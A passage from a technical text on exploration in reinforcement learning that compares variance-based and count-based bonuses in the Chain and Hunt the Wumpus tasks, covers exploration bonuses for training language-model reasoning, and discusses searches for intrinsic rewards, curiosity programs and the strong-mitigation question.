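The faster decay has an advantage in return. After 100 tries, 1/√n is still 0.1, while 1/n is 0.01, so an agent with Kolter and Ng's bonus spends less time on actions it already knows fairly well. (Neither bonus would suit the short-sighted planner in the worm corridors, which needed a recency bonus that never faded.)

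### Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the belief

The bonus of Sorg and colleagues is

$$\hat{R}_b(s,a) = \beta_R\,\sigma_{R} + \beta_T \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2_{T(s')}}$$

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the expected reward, and σ²_T(s′) is the variance of its belief about the probability of reaching s′.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the agent initially considers every probability p of the first outcome equally likely. Under this uniform prior, p and 1 − p each have a variance of 1/12, and the square root of the sum of the two variances is √(1/6), or about 0.41. After the agent has seen each outcome four times, each variance is 1/44 and the square root of the sum is about 0.21.

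If all eight observations had shown the same outcome, the figure would be 0.13, because the agent could be more certain about p. A bonus based only on n is the same in both cases.

The figure measures doubt about p, not randomness in the world. After thousands of tosses of a fair coin, the agent knows that p is close to 0.5, so the bonus is close to zero.

Prior knowledge changes the bonus more drastically. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, p must be 0 or 1. When both are equally likely, each variance is 1/4 and the square root of their sum is 0.71. A single visit shows which outcome the action has, and the bonus drops to zero. With count-based bonuses, the agent would still receive a bonus on the second and third visits, although there is nothing left to learn.

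### Why the variance bonus works

The proof has three steps. It begins with Chebyshev's inequality, according to which a random quantity with standard deviation σ is at least η away from its mean with a probability of at most σ²/η². Applied to every possible next state, this limits the error of the average model. With probability at least 1 − ρ, no transition probability is off by more than

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2_{T(s')}}$$

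Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so it is loose. In the example with four observations of each outcome and ρ = 0.05, η is 0.95. The bound then puts the true probability within 0.95 of the estimate of 0.5, a range that includes every possible probability. Bringing η down to 0.1 takes about 1,000 observations.

The second step uses this limit to show that a large enough bonus makes the planner's values optimistic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If each of the S transition probabilities is off by at most η, the average model undervalues an action by at most γSη/(1 − γ), plus a similar error in the reward. A bonus that covers both errors makes the planner's values at least as high as the true optimal values, so the agent doesn't overlook a good option for lack of data.

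The last step is to count visits. An action in a given state is "known" once its bonus has fallen below a small threshold. As long as the agent's plan is likely to stay among known actions, the planner's values are accurate. Since they are also at least as high as the optimal ones, the agent must be acting nearly optimally. Otherwise, the agent has a good chance of soon trying an action that is not yet known. Each action becomes known after a limited number of tries, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

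When experience with one action carries no information about any other, the variance bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Strehl and Littman's bonus does. Sorg concludes in his thesis that their bonus, which they derived without considering a Bayesian planner, can also be understood as compensating for planning in the average model.

The guarantee has limits that matter in practice. It assumes that the true environment was drawn from the agent's prior. The algorithm in the proof replans only when an action becomes known, whereas the agents in the experiments replan at every step. The guarantee also requires near-optimal behavior only from the agent's current state, so an agent stuck in an inescapable pit still satisfies it, because no other action would be better.

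The weights in the theorem are also far too large to use. With five states, two actions and γ = 0.95, β_T must be about 6,000 for the guarantee to hold with a probability of at least 80 percent, although the objective reward never exceeds 1. The experiments therefore used much smaller weights, which the guarantee does not cover.

### The Chain

The Chain is a standard test with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward or, in the last state, keeps it there and earns a reward of 1. The other action returns the agent to the start and earns 0.2. On each step, the agent "slips" with probability 0.2, and the effect of the action it didn't choose occurs instead.

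The best policy always tries to move forward and earns 0.368 per step. Always trying to return to the start earns only 0.160, but that reward is immediate, so an agent that explores too little may settle for it.

Sorg and colleagues tested agents with three different priors. With the full prior, the agent has to learn the effects of each action in each state separately. With the semi-tied prior, it knows everything except the two actions' slip probabilities. With the tied prior, it also knows that these two probabilities are equal. The table gives total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, on a scale ten times that of the rewards above. The best policy scores 3,677.

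| Method | Tied prior | Semi-tied prior | Full prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| β/n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| β/√n | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
| Variance bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |

BEETLE approximates planning over beliefs by compressing them. With the full prior, it did little better than an agent that always tries to return to the start, which would score about 1,600. BOSS draws several possible worlds from the belief and lets the planner choose which one to use in each state.

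With the full prior, the variance bonus closed 65 percent of the gap between the average-model agent and the best policy. Even a Bayes-optimal agent could not close the whole gap, because it too would have to spend some of its 1,000 steps learning. With the tied prior, the agent had almost nothing left to gain from a bonus.

The Chain results don't show which of the three bonuses is best, because their scores differed by at most 35 points and the standard errors were between 20 and 50. Kolter and Ng found that their bonus did better than Strehl and Littman's in a slightly different version of the test that ran for 5,000 steps, but they stress that the world is too small for a rigorous comparison.

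Kolter and Ng also varied the prior. Their agent coped well with a wrong prior when it was weak, but did worse when it was strong. A strong prior acts like many imaginary observations. If these are false, the agent starts with a bad model and receives only a small bonus for correcting it.

### Hunt the Wumpus

Sorg and colleagues' second test is based on an old computer game. The agent starts in one corner of a cave of four by four cells. A monster, the wumpus, sits in one of the other 15 cells, and each cell contains a pit with probability 0.2. The agent dies if it enters a pit or the wumpus's cell. It notices a stench in cells next to the wumpus and a breeze in cells next to a pit, but it can't tell which direction either comes from.

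The agent has a single arrow, which flies the length of the cave in the direction the agent is facing. Hitting the wumpus gives a reward of 1, and missing ends the game with a reward of 0. All other steps give a reward of −0.01. Each game has a new layout, so the agent cannot learn from its deaths, but it knows the rules and the probabilities. Sorg and colleagues tried a range of values of β for each bonus and averaged the scores over 500 games.

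| Method | Best setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | β = 0.24 | 0.508 |
| β/n | β = 0.012 | 0.293 |
| β/√n | β = 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Average model, no bonus | | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 20 sampled worlds | 0.183 |

BOSS does badly because its planner can choose which of the sampled worlds to treat as true. In one of them, the wumpus is in the agent's line of fire, so the agent turns and shoots at once. Three of the 15 possible cells lie in that line, which gives a 20 percent chance of success and, after the penalty for turning, an expected score of 0.19. BOSS also has a guarantee measured against the true environment, but that guarantee is of little use in a game that ends after two moves.

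The average-model agent walks in a straight line until it feels a breeze. It then usually shoots toward the largest unexplored area.

Counts fail here because the agent can learn about other cells from one observation. A breeze makes pits more likely in all the neighboring cells, and the absence of a breeze rules them out, before the agent has entered any of them. The variance bonus for stepping into those cells changes immediately, but the count-based bonus doesn't, because the count for each of these steps is still zero.

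Count-based bonuses also reward actions that teach the agent nothing. The agent knows exactly what happens when it turns, so the variance bonus for turning is zero. But if it has never turned left while facing north in its current cell, it still gets a count-based bonus for doing so. With β = 1, the bonus β/√n for a turn exceeds the step cost of 0.01 until the agent has made the same turn 10,000 times. Sorg and colleagues found that agents with large weights on this bonus spent most of the game on safe moves such as turning in circles. The best weight for counts was just above the step cost, where the agent behaves almost as it would without a bonus.

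The researchers tuned β on the task itself by trying 45 values for each bonus, and choosing the best of so many results favors lucky scores. Most games end with a score near 0 or 1, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02. The variance bonus's lead of more than 0.2 is too large to be explained by luck, and this bonus also did well over a wide range of weights. The small advantage of the count-based bonuses over no bonus could be due to chance.

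### Uncertainty that is not worth resolving

Even the winning agent explores too much. Sorg and colleagues report that it sometimes locates a few more pits after it has found the wumpus. By then it only needs to get into position and shoot, and most of the remaining pits don't affect that. A Bayes-optimal agent would assign no value to finding those pits, but the variance bonus rewards this agent for resolving any uncertainty, whether or not that could change its actions.

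A position that Sorg borrows from Russell and Norvig's textbook shows a similar weakness. The agent can explore three cells, two with a 31 percent chance of containing a pit and one with an 86 percent chance. If the only uncertainty is whether the agent will die, the variance bonus is β√(2p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a pit. With β = 0.24, the bonus is 0.16 for the safer cells and 0.12 for the dangerous one, so it hardly distinguishes between them. It also rewards the agent for finding out about a pit by falling in. The agent avoids the dangerous cell mainly because, in the average model, it would probably die there and lose the chance to earn 1 for the wumpus.

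Sorg and colleagues did not compute the Bayes-optimal score for the cave, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the bonus achieved. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes BAMCP, a later method that approaches Bayes-optimal planning more directly by adapting UCT to search over beliefs. For each simulated path, BAMCP draws one possible world from the current belief and follows that world's rules to the end. Its choices converge to those of the Bayes-optimal agent as the number of paths grows, and it did better than Kolter and Ng's bonus in several simulated worlds. It needs many simulations per decision, however, so the bonus remains attractive when computing time is short. A bonus can also help a search over beliefs. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) guides such a search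 by using values computed with Kolter and Ng's bonus as a potential.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also describe BOLT, which makes the transition probabilities more optimistic instead of adding a bonus to the reward. Kolter and Ng's bonus can do better than BOLT in the Chain problem when β is well tuned, but BOLT is less sensitive to the value of its parameter. BOLT's optimism is limited because probabilities cannot exceed 1, whereas a reward bonus can be arbitrarily large.

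### When the agent knows how long it has left

Information is worth less as the end approaches, since the agent has fewer chances to use it. The three bonuses don't reflect this, because they depend only on what the agent has seen.

Suppose again that a safe arm pays 0.6. The other arm now pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent considers all probabilities between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working backwards from the last pull gives the best expected total, depending on what the agent does first:

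| Pulls left | Safe arm throughout | Uncertain arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

Trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile only if at least four pulls remain. An average-model planner with a variance bonus cannot reproduce this rule with a constant bonus weight β. The standard deviation of the belief is 0.29, so the planner tries the uncertain arm whenever 0.5 + 0.29β exceeds 0.6, which happens when β is above 0.35. With β = 0.4, it would try the arm even on the last pull, where doing so lowers the expected reward by 0.1. With β = 0.3, it would never try the arm, and over many pulls it would lose almost 0.08 per pull. To match the rule, the weight has to fall below 0.35 when three pulls remain.

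Kolter and Ng's theorem ties the bonus to a horizon by setting β to 2H², where H is the number of steps over which the agent maximizes its reward. But H stays the same throughout the agent's life. A designer could replace it with the number of steps left, and the bonus would then shrink, but β would still be 2 on the last step, when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

The theorem's weight is also too large because it keeps the bonus high even for actions with high counts. In the Chain with H = 6, the weight is 72, so an action with a count of 100 would still earn a bonus of 0.71, nearly as much as the largest objective reward. The best weight that Kolter and Ng found by trial was 2.5.

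The theorem allows even more exceptions. Their number grows with |S||A|H⁶/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. For the Chain with ε = 0.1, this is about 47 million steps, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. An agent that runs for 1,000 steps could therefore act badly at every step without contradicting the theorem.

Tuning β on the task partly solves the problem. A search that scores agents over 1,000 steps will find a weight that suits that lifetime, just as the best reward for the Q-learners in Fish-or-Bait depended on their lifetime. But a constant weight is a compromise between exploring enough at the beginning and stopping exploration before the end. Neither Kolter and Ng nor Sorg and colleagues tested a bonus that shrinks as the time left decreases.

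### Counting with neural networks

In a video game or a long text, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so every visit count stays near zero. Keeping an exact belief over all possible worlds is even less practical. Deep learning methods therefore estimate uncertainty with neural networks. One approach trains several networks independently and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider this too computationally demanding for large language models and use a lighter method that estimates counts from random coin flips.

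Each time the agent visits a state, the method generates a random label, a list of numbers that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. A network learns to predict the label from the state. Because the labels are random, its best prediction is the average of all the labels that the state has received. The 1s and −1s in these labels partly cancel, so after n visits the square of each number in the average is 1/n on average. The method can therefore estimate the number of visits from the network's squared output.

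The network also gives similar outputs for similar states, so a new state that resembles many familiar ones receives a low bonus. The variance bonus likewise falls for a cell when the agent learns about it from a neighboring cell. But in the cave, the prior determines which observations are related, while this bonus relies on the network's measure of similarity, which may be wrong.

### Bonuses for language models that learn to reason

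Zhang and colleagues apply this method to training language models on problems with checkable answers, where a model tends to repeat the kinds of solutions that have worked before. Their version, MERCI, adds a bonus for unfamiliar text.

When a language model writes a solution, the state can be defined as the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). The next state is always the text with that token added, so only the reward is uncertain. This makes it simpler to calculate how uncertain the model should be about a whole solution, by adding up the variances of the separate steps and taking the square root of the total.

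Summing the variances and then taking the square root gives a smaller bonus than summing the standard deviations. If each of 100 steps has a variance of 1, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 100. Quadrupling the number of such steps doubles the bonus under the first rule and quadruples it under the second. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work, argue that the second rule makes agents spend too much time on paths that are merely long.

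Planners that use β/√n or the posterior standard deviation as a bonus add it up over the steps of a path, so they follow the second rule. This may contribute to their excessive exploration. But the first rule is right only if the errors at different steps are independent. If a solution relies on the same mistaken assumption throughout, the errors are correlated, and adding up the standard deviations is more accurate.

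MERCI also restricts where the model can earn the bonus, since a bonus for every token might encourage aimless novelty. It keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses, for example the top half, and drops any of these that are not in a run of several adjacent ones. It excludes irrelevant text, such as program code in an answer to a mathematics problem when the model has no tools. Zhang and colleagues report better results than strong baselines on mathematics and on writing database queries. The theory does not call for these filters, which makes it harder to credit the theory for the gains.

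The older guarantees do not carry over to such training because they apply to a planner that finds the best policy for its current bonuses, whereas a language model changes its policy a little with each update. The bonus also affects only training, as with the memory networks in MysteryPath.

Other researchers have had difficulty with counts. *CDE*, also from 2025, tested a simpler method that turns each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorts these lists into the cells of a grid, and counts how often each cell occurs. Different ideas share a count if the cells are too coarse, and every solution looks new if they are too fine. *CDE* reports that the lists did not distinguish well enough between different ways of reasoning, so exploration was ineffective, and it uses the model's own signals of novelty instead.

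*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) likewise considers simple counts unsuited to large decision spaces. It describes each response by the language model's internal activations, φ, and adapts what is known as an elliptic bonus. In its usual form, this is

$$\sqrt{\varphi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \varphi_i \varphi_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over earlier responses and λ is a small positive constant. If every response had a feature of its own, the bonus would be 1/√(n + λ), almost the same as Strehl and Littman's. With shared features, earlier responses also reduce the bonus for new ones that resemble them. This approach needs no additional network, which makes it easier to use with large models.

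A designer can also count final answers, which recur more often than whole solutions because many solutions lead to the same answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewards answers that the model has rarely produced, but a new way of reaching a familiar answer gets no extra bonus.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) uses the theory of count-based bonuses to justify an incentive for longer reasoning, so that the model explores more possibilities within a single response. MERCI's square root, by contrast, is meant to keep longer responses from getting too much reward. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to try a different approach, but it can also add steps from which the model learns little.

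## Searches over rewards that arrive at curiosity

People who design exploration bonuses decide in advance that the agent should explore. Singh and colleagues tested whether a search that scored agents only on the food they ate would produce a reward for playing with objects. They first reported this experiment in 2009, in the same paper as the food-and-water experiment, and described it more fully in a 2010 article.

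### Two boxes of food

The grid has 36 cells, divided into four rooms with gaps in the walls between them. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. When the agent opens a box, the box is half open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat while it is half open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. The designer gives one point per meal.

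The agent learns by Q-learning and observes its location, its hunger, the state of both boxes, and whether its cell contains food. The candidate rewards depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of them, again tuning the learner separately for each, and plotted averages over 200 sampled worlds.

In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The table shows the best reward in each condition and the best objective reward, which distinguishes only between having just eaten and being hungry.

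| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: objective | Food later: best | Food later: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
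| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward led to more meals than the objective reward in both conditions. Singh and colleagues show the totals only as curves, but report that the differences are far too large to be due to chance. In both conditions, the search found a reward that favors opening boxes, although opening a box adds nothing to the score.

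### Practice before the food arrives

When food comes later, opening a box raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step. This increase is small compared with the reward for eating, but no other action earns more during the first 10,000 steps, so the agent learns the way to both boxes and keeps opening them. With the objective reward, every step of this period earns −0.01 whatever the agent does, so it learns no preference for boxes.

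When food appears, the practiced agent only has to learn to eat at the right moment, and it probably learns this quickly. A half-open box with food in it is new to the agent, so the agent's value estimates there are still close to zero, while its estimates for familiar situations have fallen below zero. It will therefore try one action after another until it eats. The curves fit this account. From step 10,000 on, the agent with the best reward eats at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the objective reward starts slowly and speeds up as it learns to open boxes.

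Potential-based shaping would have been less reliable here. For a Q-learner, it is equivalent to choosing the initial Q-values, and 10,000 steps without food could erase these before they became useful. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for handling boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food came.

The best reward also gives more for a meal when both boxes are open, and the agent learned to run back and forth between them. The agent with the objective reward mostly stayed near one box. Suppose the walk between boxes takes six steps. An agent that stays at one box waits ten steps on average for it to close and needs two more to open it and eat, so it gets a meal every 12 steps on average. If the agent alternates, each box has had 14 steps to close by the time the agent returns, and the probability that it has closed is 0.77. Including the extra wait when the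 box is still open, a meal takes about 10.3 steps on average.

### What the designers supplied

The reward for opening boxes is not quite curiosity, because it is the same for the thousandth opening as for the first. No reward in the search could have changed with repetition, since none depended on the past. Singh and colleagues describe the behavior as play and manipulation, which fits better.

They also expected the effect to be more striking when food came later, but opening a box adds less reward in that condition (0.04) than when food is there throughout (0.12 to 0.25). A small amount may be enough when nothing competes with it. Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents ate less because they did not take the time to eat.

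The researchers' design choices made this result more likely. They included the state of the boxes among the features, picked the reward values to try after some experience with these worlds, and chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. The search found that opening a box should be rewarded, but the researchers had already singled out boxes as relevant.

Singh and colleagues likewise built novelty into their hidden-worm experiment, adding the recency bonus to the features because they expected systematic exploration to help. The search could have given the bonus a zero or negative weight, but gave it nearly all the weight. The search therefore determined the bonus's sign and size, while the researchers supplied the idea of measuring recency.

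### Rewards that depend on a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* describes a much freer search. A neural network with memory computes the reward from everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far in its life. The network isn't given a measure of novelty. Each life starts with an untrained agent that learns only from this reward, and the search adjusts the network to increase the objective return over the life. The researchers tested the method on four tasks in small grids.

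| Task | Episodes per life | What the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | An invisible goal in one of four rooms, in a new place in each life |
| Random ABC | 50 | Three objects whose values change from life to life |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | The same three values, but in boxes that need a key |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | Two objects that swap values every 250 episodes |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Two hand-designed bonuses, one based on visit counts and one on prediction errors, kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal. The network had learned from earlier lives that there is only one goal.

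In Random ABC, object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. All values in each range are equally likely, and an episode ends when the agent reaches an object. Trying A instead of C earns 0.25 less on average, but an agent that has tried both can return to the better one, which is worth 0.396 on average. Trying A and C once each and then keeping to the better one earns about 19.3 over 50 episodes, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. Agents with the learned reward came close to this strategy, going to A and C in the first few episodes and then to whichever was better.

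It also steered them away from B throughout. B's value is as uncertain as C's, so a bonus for uncertainty alone, such as the variance bonus in the Wumpus cave, would favor both equally. But B can never be better than C, and learning its exact value would not help the agent.

When the researchers gave the network only the current step instead of the whole history, agents did much worse. Judging the reward by the return of single episodes instead of the agent's whole lifetime also hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms. An episode in which the agent tries A and loses a point looks like a failure unless later episodes count too.

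The reward in Non-stationary ABC also depended on time. A few episodes before the two objects swapped values, the reward turned negative for the behavior that had worked until then. This made the agent's choices more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap. The agent could prepare this way only because the swaps came at regular intervals.

These experiments provide less evidence about how curiosity should depend on the time an agent has left. The search discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps away had less than 1 percent of the weight of an immediate one. The search therefore gave little advantage to learned rewards that took the end of a long life into account before it was near. The researchers also did not vary the length of a life within a task.

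Some hand-designed exploration bonuses for language models follow a similar rule. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds a bonus to a model's wrong solutions but not to its correct ones. As the model improves, fewer of its solutions earn the bonus, much as the learned reward in Empty Rooms stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal.

The method adds this bonus only after comparing each solution's reward with the average. Suppose a model writes four solutions and only one is correct, earning 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct solution is 0.75 above it. If each wrong solution received a bonus of 0.2 before the comparison, the average would rise to 0.4 and the correct solution's lead would shrink to 0.6. Adding the bonus afterwards keeps the lead at 0.75.

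### Searching for curiosity programs

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over short programs that compute a bonus from the agent's experience. Each program combined up to seven operations, such as neural networks, memory buffers and comparisons with similar past cases. There were about 52,000 valid programs, and the researchers tried half of them.

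Their first search selected for exploration directly, scoring each program by the number of different cells an agent visited on a grid in 2,500 steps. Unsurprisingly, the winning programs make agents explore, but the search still had to find a way to produce that behavior. Only about 0.5 percent of the programs were clearly better than the rest.

The best program, which the researchers call FAST, was new to them. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from an observation, so the network gradually learns to imitate the agent's policy. The agent earns a bonus when the predictions before and after a step differ widely, which in effect rewards it for moving between places where it tends to act differently. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of FAST.

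A second search asked how to combine the bonus i with the objective reward r. It took place in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and scored agents on the task itself. Among 2,500 candidates, the best was

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\,i_t + (t/T)\,r_t}{1 + i_t}$$

where t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. For a bonus of 0.1, this gives 0.1 at the start, whatever the objective reward is. Halfway through, it gives 0.055 + 0.45r, and at the end 0.009 + 0.91r. The agent begins by exploring alone and ends by working almost entirely for the objective reward.

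This is more direct evidence that the best reward depends on the time left. The researchers supplied t/T as an input, but the search could have produced a formula without it. The bonuses used by Kolter and Ng and by Sorg and colleagues had fixed weights, so they could not adapt to the time left. However, Alet and colleagues found their formula on one task with one curiosity program, and a different task might favor a different schedule.

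The researchers then tested the 16 best programs on two simulated walking robots, over 500,000 steps. The ranges in the table are one standard deviation around the mean reward per episode.

| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published curiosity methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The programs did about as well as methods that people had designed, although the search had scored them only on a grid. But every agent in this comparison used the formula from Lunar Lander, so even an agent with a bonus of zero received the objective reward multiplied by t/T, which is close to zero early in the agent's life. The result shows that an informative bonus is better than an uninformative one under this formula, but not how much a bonus would help an agent that simply pursued the objective reward.

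### Expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They gave a Q-learner a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$w_1\,r + w_2\,\bigl[r - Q(s,a)\bigr] + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The first term is the objective reward. The second compares the reward with what the agent expected from the action, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The researchers searched over the weights and ρ. The environment was a grid with food worth 1, poison worth −1, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. The table gives the average objective return of the best agent of each kind.

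| World | Steps in a life | Objective only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7×7, each meal sends the agent elsewhere | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

An aspiration level makes the agent explore. Each visit to a cell without food falls short of it, so the agent's value for that cell drops below zero and unvisited cells look better. The level has to suit the world. In the second world, the best level was 0.05, with which the agent earned 0.062 per step. With a level of −0.1, the agent would earn 0.1 for visiting any empty cell, so it would probably never find the food.

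Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic initial values don't fully explain this effect. That is hard to reconcile with Fish-or-Bait, where shifting the reward by a constant had the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial values. By the same rule, if γ = 0.99 and the agent's life is never interrupted, an aspiration level of 0.9 is equivalent to initial values of 90. A test that used initial values other than 90 could still find a difference.

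The expectation term also has a simpler equivalent. Writing w for the sum of the three weights and collecting the terms in Q(s, a) turns the update into

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha(1+w_2)\Bigl[\frac{w\,r - w_3\rho}{1+w_2} + \frac{\gamma}{1+w_2}\max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a higher learning rate and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). With γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.1, as in the best agent for moving food, the discount factor becomes 0.9. An agent that gets used to its rewards therefore behaves like one that gives less weight to future rewards. A conventional agent with a lower discount factor might have gained much of the same benefit.

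This also helps explain why expectations are useful when the food moves. Dubey and colleagues give an example in a world of four cells. For the conventional agent, the value of the food's cell approaches 100. With an aspiration level of 0.95 it approaches 5, and with expectations as well it approaches 1.04. When the food disappears, a value near 1 falls quickly, but a value of 100 takes a long time to fall below the value of the neighboring cell, so the conventional agent keeps waiting at the empty cell.

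On a 13×13 grid where each meal again sent the agent elsewhere, the agent with only an aspiration level had an average objective return of 103, and adding expectations raised this to 130. Aspirations can also do harm. In a simpler version, where every meal sent the agent back to the start, the agent began to avoid the food because it had visited the starting cells so often that their values had become very low. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life raised the score from 132 to 145, but the researchers chose this change by hand for that world.

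This search had less scope to produce a surprising result than the others, because Dubey and colleagues supplied all three terms and allowed only weights from 0 to 1. The search could drop a term by giving it a weight of 0, but it could not reverse the term's sign.

### An explanation of animal curiosity

Singh and colleagues use their results to explain why animals are curious. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull developed an influential theory that animals act to satisfy needs such as hunger and thirst, and that other things become rewarding only because they have accompanied the satisfying of a need. Exploration does not fit this theory well. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. In a study that Harry Harlow published in 1950, monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward.

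Children also start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Exploration stays attractive even when neither follows, whereas a learned reward loses its appeal unless the original reward sometimes follows it. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built the reward for exploring into animals.

The box experiments suggest why evolution would produce curiosity. Evolution favors animals that leave more offspring, as the search favored agents that ate more. If animals have too little time to learn which actions lead to offspring, those that also find useful intermediate steps rewarding can do better. On this view, curiosity and hunger differ only in degree, because play and eating are both means to reproduction, though eating is more closely connected to it. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson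 and Swinkels (2006), who hold that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only the number of its descendants, but that other agents benefit from also valuing eating and sex.

The experiments show that a search can favor rewards for exploring or handling objects, but not that animals acquired curiosity in this way. The search compared rewards over many simulated lives, while natural selection acts on single lives in which luck plays a large part, so a reward with a small advantage might not be selected. Singh and colleagues deliberately leave open how evolution carries out its search.

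The outcome also depends on the worlds the researchers chose. In the box experiment, practice always helped because the food always came. If the boxes had stayed empty, the reward for opening them would have been useless. The agents also lost only time by exploring, whereas an animal that explores may use up energy or meet a predator. The account therefore predicts curiosity only where exploring has usually been worth its risks, and testing it would require estimates of those risks for real animals.

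Evolution could also have built in exploratory behavior directly, without a reward for it. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* also tested two methods that pass on a trained policy from earlier lives instead of a reward. With either method, agents did well from the start, because they already knew how to move around. One method did better overall than the inherited reward, and the other did worse. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited policies did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the reward. A built-in reward for exploring may likewise be more useful to an animal whose body changes as it grows, because the animal can learn new movements to reach the same places.

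## Whether searching for a reward repays its computation

In the food-and-water experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Even with one lifetime per reward, that is 243 million simulated steps. The conventional agent was given none of this computation, which could have gone into deeper planning, a better model or a direct search for a policy. An experiment that leaves the search's computation out of the comparison shows only that a better reward exists.

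Sorg acknowledges in his thesis that he ignored the computation needed to find a reward. The comparisons of the recency bonus with a planner that searches two steps deeper, and of learned Atari bonuses with larger searches, also left it out.

### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that some internal reward gives the agent a higher expected objective return than the objective reward does, however the designer found it. Strong mitigation means that an agent that spends part of its resources on searching for a reward does better than a conventional agent that spends them all on acting well:

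$$\max_{\theta:\;\mathrm{Res}(CA(\theta))\,\le\,\tau} U(CA(\theta)) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\;\mathrm{Res}(A(\theta))\,\le\,\tau} U(A(\theta))$$

Here A(θ) is a conventional agent with settings θ, such as its planning depth, and CA(θ) is the same agent with a reward search C added. Res is the computation an agent uses, τ is the limit on it, and U is the expected objective return. Each agent may use its own best settings. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond per decision, and planning takes 1 millisecond at depth 8 and 0.3 milliseconds at depth 5. The depth-5 planner then has 0.7 milliseconds left for the reward search. If the search fits in that time, strong mitigation holds when the depth-5 planner with the search has a higher expected objective return than the depth-8 planner without it.

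### A search for rewards inside the agent

Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts, a critic that chooses rewards and an actor that pursues them. At every step:

1. The critic observes the environment, the actor's internal state and the latest objective reward.
2. The critic chooses a reward function and gives it to the actor.
3. The actor plans with that reward function and takes an action.

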